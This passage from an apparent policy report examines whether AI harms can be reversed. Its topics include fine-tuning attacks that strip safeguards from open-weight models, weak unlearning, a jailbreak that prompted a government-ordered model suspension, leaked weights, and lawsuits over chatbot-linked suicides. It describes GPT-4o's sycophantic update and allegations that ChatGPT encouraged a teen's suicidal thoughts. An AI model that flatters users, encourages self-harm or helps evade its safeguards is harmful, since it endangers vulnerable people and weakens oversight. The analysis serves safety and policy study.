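Filtering looks far weaker in *DETER* than in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because the two experiments measured different things. *DETER* measured how well a model predicted medical writing, while *Deep Ignorance* tested it on specialised facts. A model can pick up the vocabulary and style of a subject long before it can answer hard questions about it. Medicine is also a much broader subject, with plenty of text available for retraining. Both experiments support the claim that filtering makes retraining harder, but neither gives developers a reliable estimate of how many tokens retraining would take for a different model and subject.

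### Resisting changes and removing knowledge

Other defences modify the finished model rather than its original training. In tamper-resistant training, developers try to adjust the weights so that later training will not restore the dangerous ability. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking for comparison and found that it reduced their model's general ability only slightly, but it soon stopped working when they retrained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles unrelated to weapons. They chose not to test a better-known method, TAR, because earlier researchers had found that it resisted retraining poorly and left models less fluent and less capable on other subjects.

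It is hard to say which method is best, because researchers have tested their defences against different attacks and scored them differently. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced a common test and applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. Tse and colleagues, who reviewed the field for their risk framework, conclude that current safeguards typically fail against at least some of the changes a user could make to a model.

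Unlearning is an attempt to delete selected knowledge from a trained model. Reliable unlearning would let a developer clean an existing model instead of paying to train a new one, but so far it mostly hides the knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests in which retraining recovered more than 88% of what leading methods had supposedly removed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that retraining on a small collection of text can be enough to recover the knowledge, and that one evaluation found unlearning no more robust in practice than refusal training. O'Brien and colleagues add that existing methods are prone to major side effects.

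In one approach to the problem described in the survey, the developer simulates an attacker during unlearning and trains the model to withstand the worst small change to its weights. Even if a method worked, the developer would have to apply it before release.

### Testing the worst case before release

If safeguards may not last, a developer can remove them itself, see how dangerous the model becomes, and then decide whether to publish it. Tse and colleagues consider this test necessary before any open-weight release.

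OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and over a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model as this attacker might, to comply with dangerous requests and to perform as well as possible at biology and cyberattacks. They then compared it with OpenAI's hosted o3 model, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

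In biology, the retrained model was slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four main tests and worse on the others. It generally beat the other open models, but usually by a small margin. Outside testers at the nonprofit SecureBio found it about as good as o3 and three to five percentage points better than DeepSeek's model. Training for cyberattacks achieved little. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach the High level even after this training.

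In this comparison, OpenAI probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what its competitors' models could already do, because it did not retrain those models. But it may have understated what gpt-oss could do, because its training data were limited and its tools fairly basic. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although it published enough for others to criticise the method.

The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes a similar test that Thinking Machines ran before releasing Inkling, an open-weight model, on July 15, 2026. Four outside organisations also examined the model. The company trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found that these versions gave no help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what existing open models gave. It accepts that refusals are not a durable safeguard, so it justifies the release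 by arguing that Inkling adds little to the help already available from other open models.

That argument is weaker when many developers use it in turn. Suppose each new open model is 5% more dangerous than the best one before it. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, yet after 14 releases the danger has nearly doubled. Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

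Thinking Machines also describes an intermediate option, which it sells. Customers retrain a model through an online service while the company keeps the weights, watches for misuse and can cut off access. Customers get much of the benefit of an open model, but not the independence from a supplier that makes some of them want open weights.

### How long a dangerous ability stays withdrawable

Withdrawing a hosted model achieves less once an open-weight model can do the same thing. Suppose a company releases a hosted model in January and discovers in March that it is useful for attacks. If open models are six months behind, one of similar ability will appear around July. Withdrawing the hosted model in March would then keep the ability from the public for about four months.

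Several groups have estimated the lag. For general ability, Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index, while *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days until an open model matches an earlier frontier score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Digital Watch reports CAISI's estimate for one Chinese model in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. For cyberattacks, Barry gives figures in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and The Decoder, a news site, reports figures from the UK AI Security Institute.

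| Ability measured | Source | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| General, average from January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| General, December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro; 177 days for Amazon's Ergo |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| General, DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | CAISI, in Digital Watch | 8 months |
| Cyberattacks, October 2026 | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
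| Cyberattacks, 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, in The Decoder | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 sets of problems, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably the better guide to how it handles unfamiliar work. If so, some of the shorter estimates may understate the lag.

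Even the longest estimate is less than a year, and the lag varies by ability. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind the hosted models in general, but only about four months behind in cyberattacks, where its closest match was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. The lag would grow if the developers of the best open models started keeping their most dangerous versions on their own servers, and it could disappear suddenly if a leading company published its weights or someone stole them.

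### Changes after the tests

A trial or a worst-case test measures what people could do with a model at the time. People can later connect the same weights to better search tools, laboratory software or programs that divide a long job among several models. For this reason, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Retraining a model also takes engineering skill today, but AI systems that write and run code can increasingly supply it, so a defence that would have stopped an amateur in 2025 may not stop the same person with a capable AI assistant.

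An old release does not necessarily grow more dangerous as tools improve, because better open models are usually available by then and an attacker would normally choose one of those. The old model's marginal risk may then fall close to zero even though people can do more with it than before. The risk would stay high mainly if later models were better protected or their developers stopped publishing weights, since attackers would then have more reason to use the unprotected older copies.

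Defences outside the model, such as repaired software or a new vaccine, can reduce the danger from every copy at once, but improvements to the models themselves, such as a better filtering method, don't change copies already in circulation.

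## Observed withdrawals: what happened when AI models were pulled back

Companies have pulled back released AI models several times since 2023, sometimes under pressure. Providers of hosted models could cut off every user within about a day. No developer has done that for weights people had already downloaded, although use of at least one withdrawn model later fell.

### Hosted models

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began updating GPT-4o, a hosted model, for ChatGPT users. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several training changes that had each looked like an improvement. One change rewarded the model for the kind of answer that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like agreement.

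OpenAI's tests did not detect the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update. The model did well on the usual evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it first liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. By Sunday it was clear the release had been a mistake. That night OpenAI quickly reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a hosted model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

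OpenAI took longer to notice the model's flattery than to remove it, even though anyone who chatted with the model could see it. A provider might need months to notice that a model was helping a few criminals. OpenAI also had a working older version to put back, so its users lost very little.

A withdrawal in June 2026 disrupted users much more. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a US government directive suspending all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Just after midnight, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the company had already disabled both models for everyone, so the shutdown took about seven hours at most.

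According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. The Commerce Department acted under its export control powers. Under American export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner can count as an export even when both people are in the United States. The directive covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

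A website can estimate a visitor's location from an internet address, but the address does not reveal citizenship. A user in Boston may be French. As Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time. Switching the models off for everyone was the only way to be sure of obeying that evening. A provider that had checked identities in advance could have cut off only one group, but all its users would have had to give up some privacy.

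On June 30, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls and said it would begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, 2026, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*). The Commerce Department had by then reviewed its security concerns, according to Miller (2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). While access was suspended, customers could use Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

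It is hard to say whether the shutdown prevented any harm. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the jailbreak and found that it had identified only a few minor software flaws that were already known. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak. If so, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have switched to another model. But these claims come from Anthropic, which opposed the order, and the government had not published the order when Just Security examined it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

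Restoring a hosted model is about as easy as withdrawing it. Anthropic's customers regained access to both models after 19 days, although they could not recover the time they had lost. A mistaken recall is therefore easier to correct than a mistaken release of weights. The ease of recall may also tempt officials to act on weak evidence. Anthropic argued that if the government responded to every narrow jailbreak with a recall, it would essentially halt new releases across the industry, because no company can yet prevent all jailbreaks.

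Withdrawing a model also requires knowing which model to withdraw. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) reports that an attacker used AI agents against the hosting site's systems, and that the company did not know whether the agents ran on a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. In such a case, no provider can tell whether switching off its own model would stop the attacker.

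### Leaked and open weights

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. A week later, someone posted on the forum 4chan a link to the complete weights, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central copy for Meta to delete.

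The programmer Shawn Presser, writing as shawwn, then published *llama-dl*, a script for downloading the weights faster. It used a private download link that Meta had issued to the person who leaked the weights. Meta closed the link a couple of hours later, but Presser had already copied all 219 gigabytes to another server. The script then fetched the files from that server, and a full download took 98 minutes.

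On March 20, more than two weeks after the leak, Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about Presser's page. GitHub applied Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023) to all 403 repositories in the page's network, most of them copies that other users had made. Presser's page contained only the script, so the takedown did not remove the weights, which were on other computers. GitHub also restores removed material after 10 to 14 days if the person who posted it objects, unless the copyright owner sues, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*.

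That June, Hawley (2023) and another US senator, Richard Blumenthal, asked Meta what it had done to limit the damage, including any takedown notices it had sent. They acknowledged that open models benefit research and competition, but contrasted hosted models, which companies can update in response to abuse, with open ones that "will always be available to bad actors".

Mistral, a French developer, did not try to recall its model after a similar leak. In January 2024, an employee of one of its early customers posted a compressed copy of an older Mistral model online under the name Miqu. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and suggested that the poster credit the company.

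Microsoft acted much faster than Meta but still could not recall its model. Its researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2 in mid-April 2024 and deleted them within hours because they had forgotten a required test for toxic answers. Company rules required approval from its Deployment Safety Board before any release, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. Several people had already downloaded the model and reposted it, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, which rented out access to open models, had also begun offering it and then ran its own toxicity tests, described in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

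People went on using WizardLM-2 for more than two years. A copy that the user alpindale posted on Hugging Face, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, was downloaded 9,808 times in one month in mid-2026. Such counts overstate the number of people involved, because automated systems may download the same file repeatedly, but they also leave out copies shared privately. In May 2026 the model ranked 240th in weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where companies rent out access to AI models. OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* records that no provider there has served the model since November 18, 2026, though the weights may well remain on other sites and private machines.

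Microsoft withdrew another model, VibeVoice, in 2025 because of misuse. The model turns text into realistic speech, with up to four speakers and recordings as long as 90 minutes. Microsoft published it on August 25. On September 5, the company announced that it had removed the code because people had used the model in ways inconsistent with its purpose (*VibeVoice*, 2025). It did not describe the misuse. Microsoft also withdrew the weights of the larger version, but a user had already copied them by September 4, according to *vibevoice-models*.

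The following spring, at least one copy of the larger version, cstr's *VibeVoice 7B GGUF*, which was converted to run on ordinary computers, still had 1,890 downloads in a month. Microsoft kept the smaller version available, and its *VibeVoice* page on Hugging Face listed about 35,100 downloads for that version in early 2026. The comparison is rough because the larger version has several copies and the counts come from different months. But withdrawing an official version probably reduces use, because many people take whatever is easiest to find.

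A ban by a hosting site can also fail because the site gives notice. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced under pressure from payment processors that it would ban models designed to imitate real people, which some users had used to make nonconsensual pornography. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models, and its users organised a campaign to save them. By July, more than 5,000 were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Notice gives honest users of a hosted service time they may need to switch to another one, but when the files can be downloaded, it also gives everyone time to copy them.

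| Model | Trigger | Time taken | What was withdrawn | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Excessive flattery | About five days after release began, including one for the rollback | The updated version | Answers that users had already received |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Government order over a suspected jailbreak | About seven hours at most | Both models, for 19 days | Older Claude models and all earlier answers |
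| LLaMA, 2023 | Leak by a recipient | Hours to close the link; over two weeks to send the GitHub notice | One download link and 403 repositories | The BitTorrent copies and private copies |
| WizardLM-2, 2024 | A missed safety test | Hours | The official weights | Reposted copies and commercial services |
| VibeVoice, larger version, 2025 | Misuse | About 11 days after release | The official weights and code | Reposted copies and the smaller version |
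| Civitai's imitation models, 2025 | Pressure from payment processors | A short notice period | Models of real people | More than 5,000 copies on Hugging Face |

None of these developers was trying to withdraw open weights because of a proven catastrophic danger. A government that feared mass deaths would try much harder than Microsoft did over a missed test, but no case yet shows how much more it could achieve.

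### Theft, imitation and outputs

A hosted model may also be impossible to recall if someone steals its weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft, and LLaMA and Miqu both leaked through people with legitimate access. A thief who published the weights would make the model open, but a government or criminal group might prefer to keep the weights secret. The developer could then shut down its own service, wrongly believing that nobody could still use the model.

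A developer cannot revoke stolen weights as it can a stolen password, because the weights run without contacting its servers. Its best chance of containing them is to discover the theft before the thief passes them on, when only one computer or group may hold them. A developer that relies on switching a model off therefore has to keep the weights secure for as long as the model remains dangerous.

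People can copy some of a model's abilities without taking its weights by sending a hosted model many questions and training another model to give similar answers, a technique called distillation. In March 2023, Stanford researchers made a model called Alpaca this way for less than $600, by training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. According to Hawley and Blumenthal's letter, the researchers soon took Alpaca down because it gave false and troubling answers. But they had already published the examples and training code, so other people could repeat the experiment.

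Other AI models also helped to train WizardLM-2, through what its developers described as a fully AI-powered synthetic system. Withdrawing those models afterwards would not have changed WizardLM-2.

Distillation usually gives a weaker copy than theft. The new model learns only from the answers its makers collected, and they need a capable model to start from. Safeguards that make the hosted model refuse dangerous requests also keep answers to those requests out of the training data, unless someone gets around the safeguards. The provider can also find and block accounts that send suspiciously large numbers of questions. While Fable 5 was unavailable, nobody could collect new answers from it through Anthropic's service, but anyone who had saved earlier ones could continue training.

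Outputs can also do harm after a model is withdrawn. OpenAI's rollback did not undo anything that people had done on GPT-4o's advice over the weekend. If Mythos 5 had found a serious software flaw on June 11, whoever had asked would still have known about it on June 13. The danger would last until the software's maker fixed the flaw and users installed the fix. To remove a fake recording made with VibeVoice, every website carrying it would have to delete it. In both cases, the people who would have to limit the harm don't control the model.

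### How far released weights can be recalled

In each of these cases, the developer or hosting site failed to retrieve every copy of the weights. But most people will use an open model only if they can find it on a website, have suitable hardware to run it, and prefer it to newer models. Each of these conditions gives governments and companies some influence over how many people use a withdrawn model.

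Hugging Face has been the main global platform for open weights since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, whose data cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. If Hugging Face removed a popular model and its known copies, many casual users would probably choose another model.

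Developers often have little legal power to demand that copies of a model be taken down. Meta could send a copyright complaint about LLaMA because its licence restricted who could use the model, although it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. Microsoft had published WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice under licences that let anyone copy and share them. The person who posted a copy called *VibeVoice 7B* on Hugging Face relies on that licence and invites anyone who disagrees to file a complaint. A developer may therefore have a better legal claim after a leak than after a deliberate release that it regrets. Hugging Face could still delete a model under its own rules or because a government ordered it to.

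Some people also save models before anyone tries to withdraw them. Volunteers maintain *backups*, a collection on Hugging Face that has included DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model with 685 billion weights. Hugging Face could easily delete the collection, but the volunteers could keep further copies on their own drives.

Hardware is a barrier mainly for the largest models. The copied version of VibeVoice needs about 13.3 gigabytes of memory, according to *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp*, and can produce 52 seconds of speech in about nine seconds on a high-end gaming graphics card. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) shows that open models released between mid-June and mid-July 2026 ranged from 0.56 billion to 952 billion weights. Limiting access to expensive chips would barely affect the small models.

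Even a large model may need less hardware than its size suggests. The biggest LLaMA model has 65 billion weights, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. A user fitted it onto a single 80-gigabyte chip, which cost $1.50 an hour to rent, by storing each weight in one byte. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion weights, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Stored the same way, it would need at least ten such chips, which would cost about $15 an hour to rent at that price. Few people own that many chips, but many could afford to rent them for a day.

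Hardware therefore restricts the use of a withdrawn model mainly when the companies that rent out chips or models cooperate. If they refused to run it, customers without their own machines would lose access, but a large organisation could still run it on its own computers. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to investigate the July attack after the safeguards on hosted models blocked its requests. An effective recall would have taken GLM-5.2 away from the defenders, while an attacker with enough hardware could have kept a private copy.

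A withdrawn model also becomes less attractive as better ones appear, which probably explains much of WizardLM-2's decline. Presser made a similar prediction about LLaMA in 2023, noting that people had called OpenAI's much smaller GPT-2 dangerous in 2019 and had largely forgotten it four years later. But old models do not always fall out of use. In the first eight months of 2026, no model released that year was among Hugging Face's 25 most downloaded. Small models account for most downloads, so the ranking is better evidence about cheap, routine uses than about frontier models. A model made to imitate a particular person may also keep its value for years, because a newer general-purpose model may not be able to reproduce that person's face.

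Copies of an old model remain as capable when fewer people use them. The model's marginal risk falls only because people can get the same help from newer models.

How much a partial recall achieves depends on how many users it takes to cause the harm. Suppose delisting a model and refusing to rent it out cut its users from 100,000 to 1,000. If every user sent the same amount of spam, the spam would fall by 99%. But if five of the original users wanted to build a weapon, all five might be among the remaining 1,000, because they would have had the strongest reasons to save a copy and find hardware.

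## Court cases and inquiries: permanent harm to individuals

Several American families blame chatbots for a relative's suicide and have sued the companies that run them. Switching off a chatbot would not reverse such a death. These cases, like older ones over wrongful arrests and false debts, concern harm that was permanent for the victim but too limited in scale to count as a catastrophe.

### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

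In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide. He had been having sexualised conversations on Character.AI, a service where people chat with AI versions of real or fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, along with its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed some of the technology. In January 2026 the defendants agreed in principle to settle *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the terms were secret and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. ABC17 News reported that the defendants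 also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas.

Character.AI could have changed its hosted chatbots for everyone at once. It added some safeguards in late 2024, but did not announce a ban on open-ended chats for users under 18 until October 2025, 20 months after Sewell's death. By then it faced several lawsuits and a federal inquiry, so it is hard to say how much Garcia's suit contributed to the ban. The families' lawyers worried that a sudden ban might hurt teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbots.

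Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them. They sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI allegedly had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

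OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's defence that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that Adam told it his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it. Neither point settles the case, because a chatbot that repeatedly recommends help can still give a dangerous answer. But a court will have to consider what Adam would have done without ChatGPT, which is harder to establish than whether a faulty brake caused a car crash.

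*Raine v. OpenAI* is moving slowly. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy's *Order Re* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026) grouped it with 11 similar cases and paused them all until a new judge could take over. Adam's father had opposed the grouping. In August, a year after the Raines sued, the new judge was still appointing lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No court has decided whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

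Five of the eight cases that the plaintiffs' lawyers first asked the court to group concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two for people who say months of conversations with ChatGPT made them psychotic. Lawyers for these two people say both are recovering but may never heal completely.

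Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly allege that OpenAI advertised its products as safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms range from encouraging suicide to giving poor tax advice. Such suits can cover losses too small for any one customer to take to court.

### Wrongful arrests and false debts

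In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, after face-recognition software matched his driving licence photo to a blurred image of a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours. In 2024 the city agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and to stop officers from arresting anyone based on a face-recognition match alone.

The remedy came too late for Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when the same police force arrested her for a carjacking in February 2023 after another false match. Williams's suit was still under way. By early 2025 *The Washington Post* had found at least eight such arrests in the United States. There may be more, because police do not always tell suspects that they used the software.

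Two scandals over public benefits, both involving automated systems much simpler than a frontier model, affected far more people. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to flag childcare benefit claims that might be wrong, and the model could give claimants who were not Dutch citizens a higher risk score. Officials then treated many parents as fraudsters over small mistakes and demanded full repayment, in some cases tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000.

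Some of these parents also lost custody of their children. The national statistics office counted 1,675 children of victims whom the authorities had placed outside the home between 2015 and 2021. It compared the victims with similar families and found no sign that the scandal had made such measures more likely on average. Debt may still have helped separate particular families, and while the €30,000 could pay off their debts, it could not restore the years they spent apart.

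Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran nationally from 2016 to 2019, relied on simple arithmetic. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 two-week periods, even though benefits in Australia depend on the income in each period. If a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, the system would assign A$500 of income to every period, including those with none, and calculate that the student owed money.

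The government unlawfully demanded about A$1.8 billion from some 433,000 people. It announced refunds in 2020, and a court approved a further A$112 million for victims in 2021. A royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might be unlawful. A binding legal check then might have prevented the scheme from starting.

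The scale of a harm does not determine whether it is permanent. Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people, but most of them lost money that the government could return. No payment can undo Williams's arrest, although it harmed only one family.

### Intimate images that keep circulating

In January 2026 Elon Musk's AI company restricted the image tools of its chatbot, Grok, after users had made many sexual deepfakes of women and children. The restrictions stopped some new images but did not affect those already in circulation. Women depicted in the images have brought a proposed class action. A federal judge in California refused to pause or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

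The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, websites and apps that host users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to delete identical copies they know of. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

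The Act gives victims a quick but incomplete way to limit the spread of an image. The victim has to find the image and write to each site, and thousands of people may see or save it within 48 hours. A cropped copy may no longer count as identical, and the Act does not reach copies on private phones. Critics also fear that sites will delete lawful pictures because they have so little time to check.

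A duty to remove the images also does not stop people from using the tools that make them. Since December 2, 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has banned anyone from selling or supplying an AI system in the EU that is meant for making realistic intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers general image tools if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them.

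The EU says it made this rule because the harm can be serious and lasting and the tools allow abuse on a large scale. The rule applies before harm occurs, even though the harm affects people one at a time, so legislators do not reserve such rules for catastrophes. When people get around a tool's safeguards, the provider must take whatever corrective measures are reasonable given how it released the system. The regulation gives open-source release as an example. The developer of an open-weight image model can do little after release, so it has to meet most of its duty beforehand.

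### What the law can do after permanent harm

The cases differ greatly in how long people waited for a remedy and in what they received.

| Case | What nobody can undo | Remedy | When it came |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | A boy's death | A settlement on secret terms | Nearly two years after the death |
| *Raine* | A boy's death | None so far | The suit is more than 15 months old |
| Williams | An arrest and 30 hours in custody | $300,000 and new police rules | About four and a half years after the arrest |
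| Dutch benefits | Years that parents and children spent apart | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent | From 2021, with some parents still waiting for full compensation in 2025 |
| Robodebt | Deaths and years of distress | Refunds and compensation | From 2020, with a further settlement in 2025 |
| Intimate deepfakes | Exposure to everyone who saw the image | Removal by each site that receives a request | 48 hours after each valid request |

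Death is as irreversible as any harm AI could cause, yet lawmakers leave many deadly risks largely to the courts. One reason is that companies are more careful when they might have to pay damages, as Shavell's theory predicts, at least if they can afford to pay and expect to be sued. OpenAI published plans for better safeguards on the day the Raines sued.

Somebody can also often change whatever caused the harm. Detroit changed its rules for arrests, and Character.AI restricted access for minors. A court can also order a change before anyone dies. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco judge to keep her ex-boyfriend off ChatGPT because she feared he would use it to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. Within days, the judge ordered OpenAI to keep it blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged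 Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. If he had run an open-weight model on his own laptop, OpenAI would have had no account to block and no logs to hand over.

These harms also left courts and parliaments able to respond. After Sewell Setzer's death, a Florida court heard his mother's case, and the Dutch parliament investigated the tax authority. If someone used AI to take control of the courts and parliament, victims would have nowhere to seek a remedy, even if nobody had died.

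Bereaved families can fairly object that compensation does not undo the harm. Garcia's settlement did not bring back her son, and any benefit from safer chatbots goes to other people's children. Relying on wrongful death lawsuits also means acting only after someone has died. Secret settlements make matters worse, because other companies cannot see how much the defendant paid and no higher court rules on who was responsible.

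The objection is right that victims can suffer permanent harm, so it makes more sense to call a harm correctable when the law can still compensate the survivors, change the source and prevent a repetition. If the term meant that the law could restore the victim, many product cases would have to leave the correctable group, because faulty cars and medicines have always killed people. A chatbot death is correctable under the first definition, although the death itself is permanent. This does not make the death acceptable, or mean that waiting for such harm is the best policy.

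### Whether discriminatory decisions are correctable

The sorting also treats discrimination as correctable, which is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, under which no harm to health, safety or fundamental rights counts as easily reversible. That rule is in Article 7(2)(i), one of 11 criteria that the European Commission must consider before it adds a use of AI to the high-risk list. Uses on the list are subject to duties such as testing and human oversight.

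On a broad reading, EU law places discrimination among the harms that need rules in advance, because it violates a fundamental right. Point (k) supports this reading, since it requires the Commission to leave out claims for damages when it assesses whether victims can already get redress under EU law. Legislators apparently agreed with the bereaved families that a payment does not correct the harm.

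On a narrow reading, point (i) only prevents the Commission from leaving a use off the list on the grounds that its mistakes are easy to fix. The clause covers everything from a sprained wrist to a death, so we cannot tell from it where discrimination falls in that range. Most high-risk uses also remain legal, which suggests legislators thought companies could manage the danger.

The narrow reading is closer to the text, but the Dutch case gives some support to the broad one. The tax authority could stop using nationality in its risk scores and return money, but it could not give anyone back their childhood. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *HALF*, a method for scoring bias in language models. They give bias in recruitment, medicine, law and mental health three times the weight of bias in news summaries because it can do irreversible harm. They assume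 this rather than test it, and they acknowledge that the categories are partly subjective.

It is therefore best to classify discriminatory decisions by their effects. If a rejected applicant gets the job a month later, money can make up for most of what they lost. The harm is permanent when a biased system helps send someone to prison or causes a doctor to miss a patient's illness.

Article 7 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses on this list, which include recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

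### A small risk and 1.2 billion users

When the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the San Francisco Superior Court to group their cases, they argued that ChatGPT put consumers at risk "at an industrial scale" and cited its 700 million weekly users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in September 2026.

Suppose a chatbot with 1.2 billion users causes one death a year for every 10 million of them. Nobody has measured the real rate, but this one would mean 120 deaths a year, or about one every three days, with no single catastrophe. A rule that applied only to incidents with more than 50 deaths, the threshold in OpenAI's governance framework, would not cover any of these deaths.

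These deaths would also be hard to detect in official statistics. About nine people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 108,000 of the chatbot's users would die by suicide anyway, and chance alone could move that total by several hundred from one year to the next, so an extra 120 would not stand out. Investigators would have to identify the extra deaths individually by reading each person's conversations with the chatbot.

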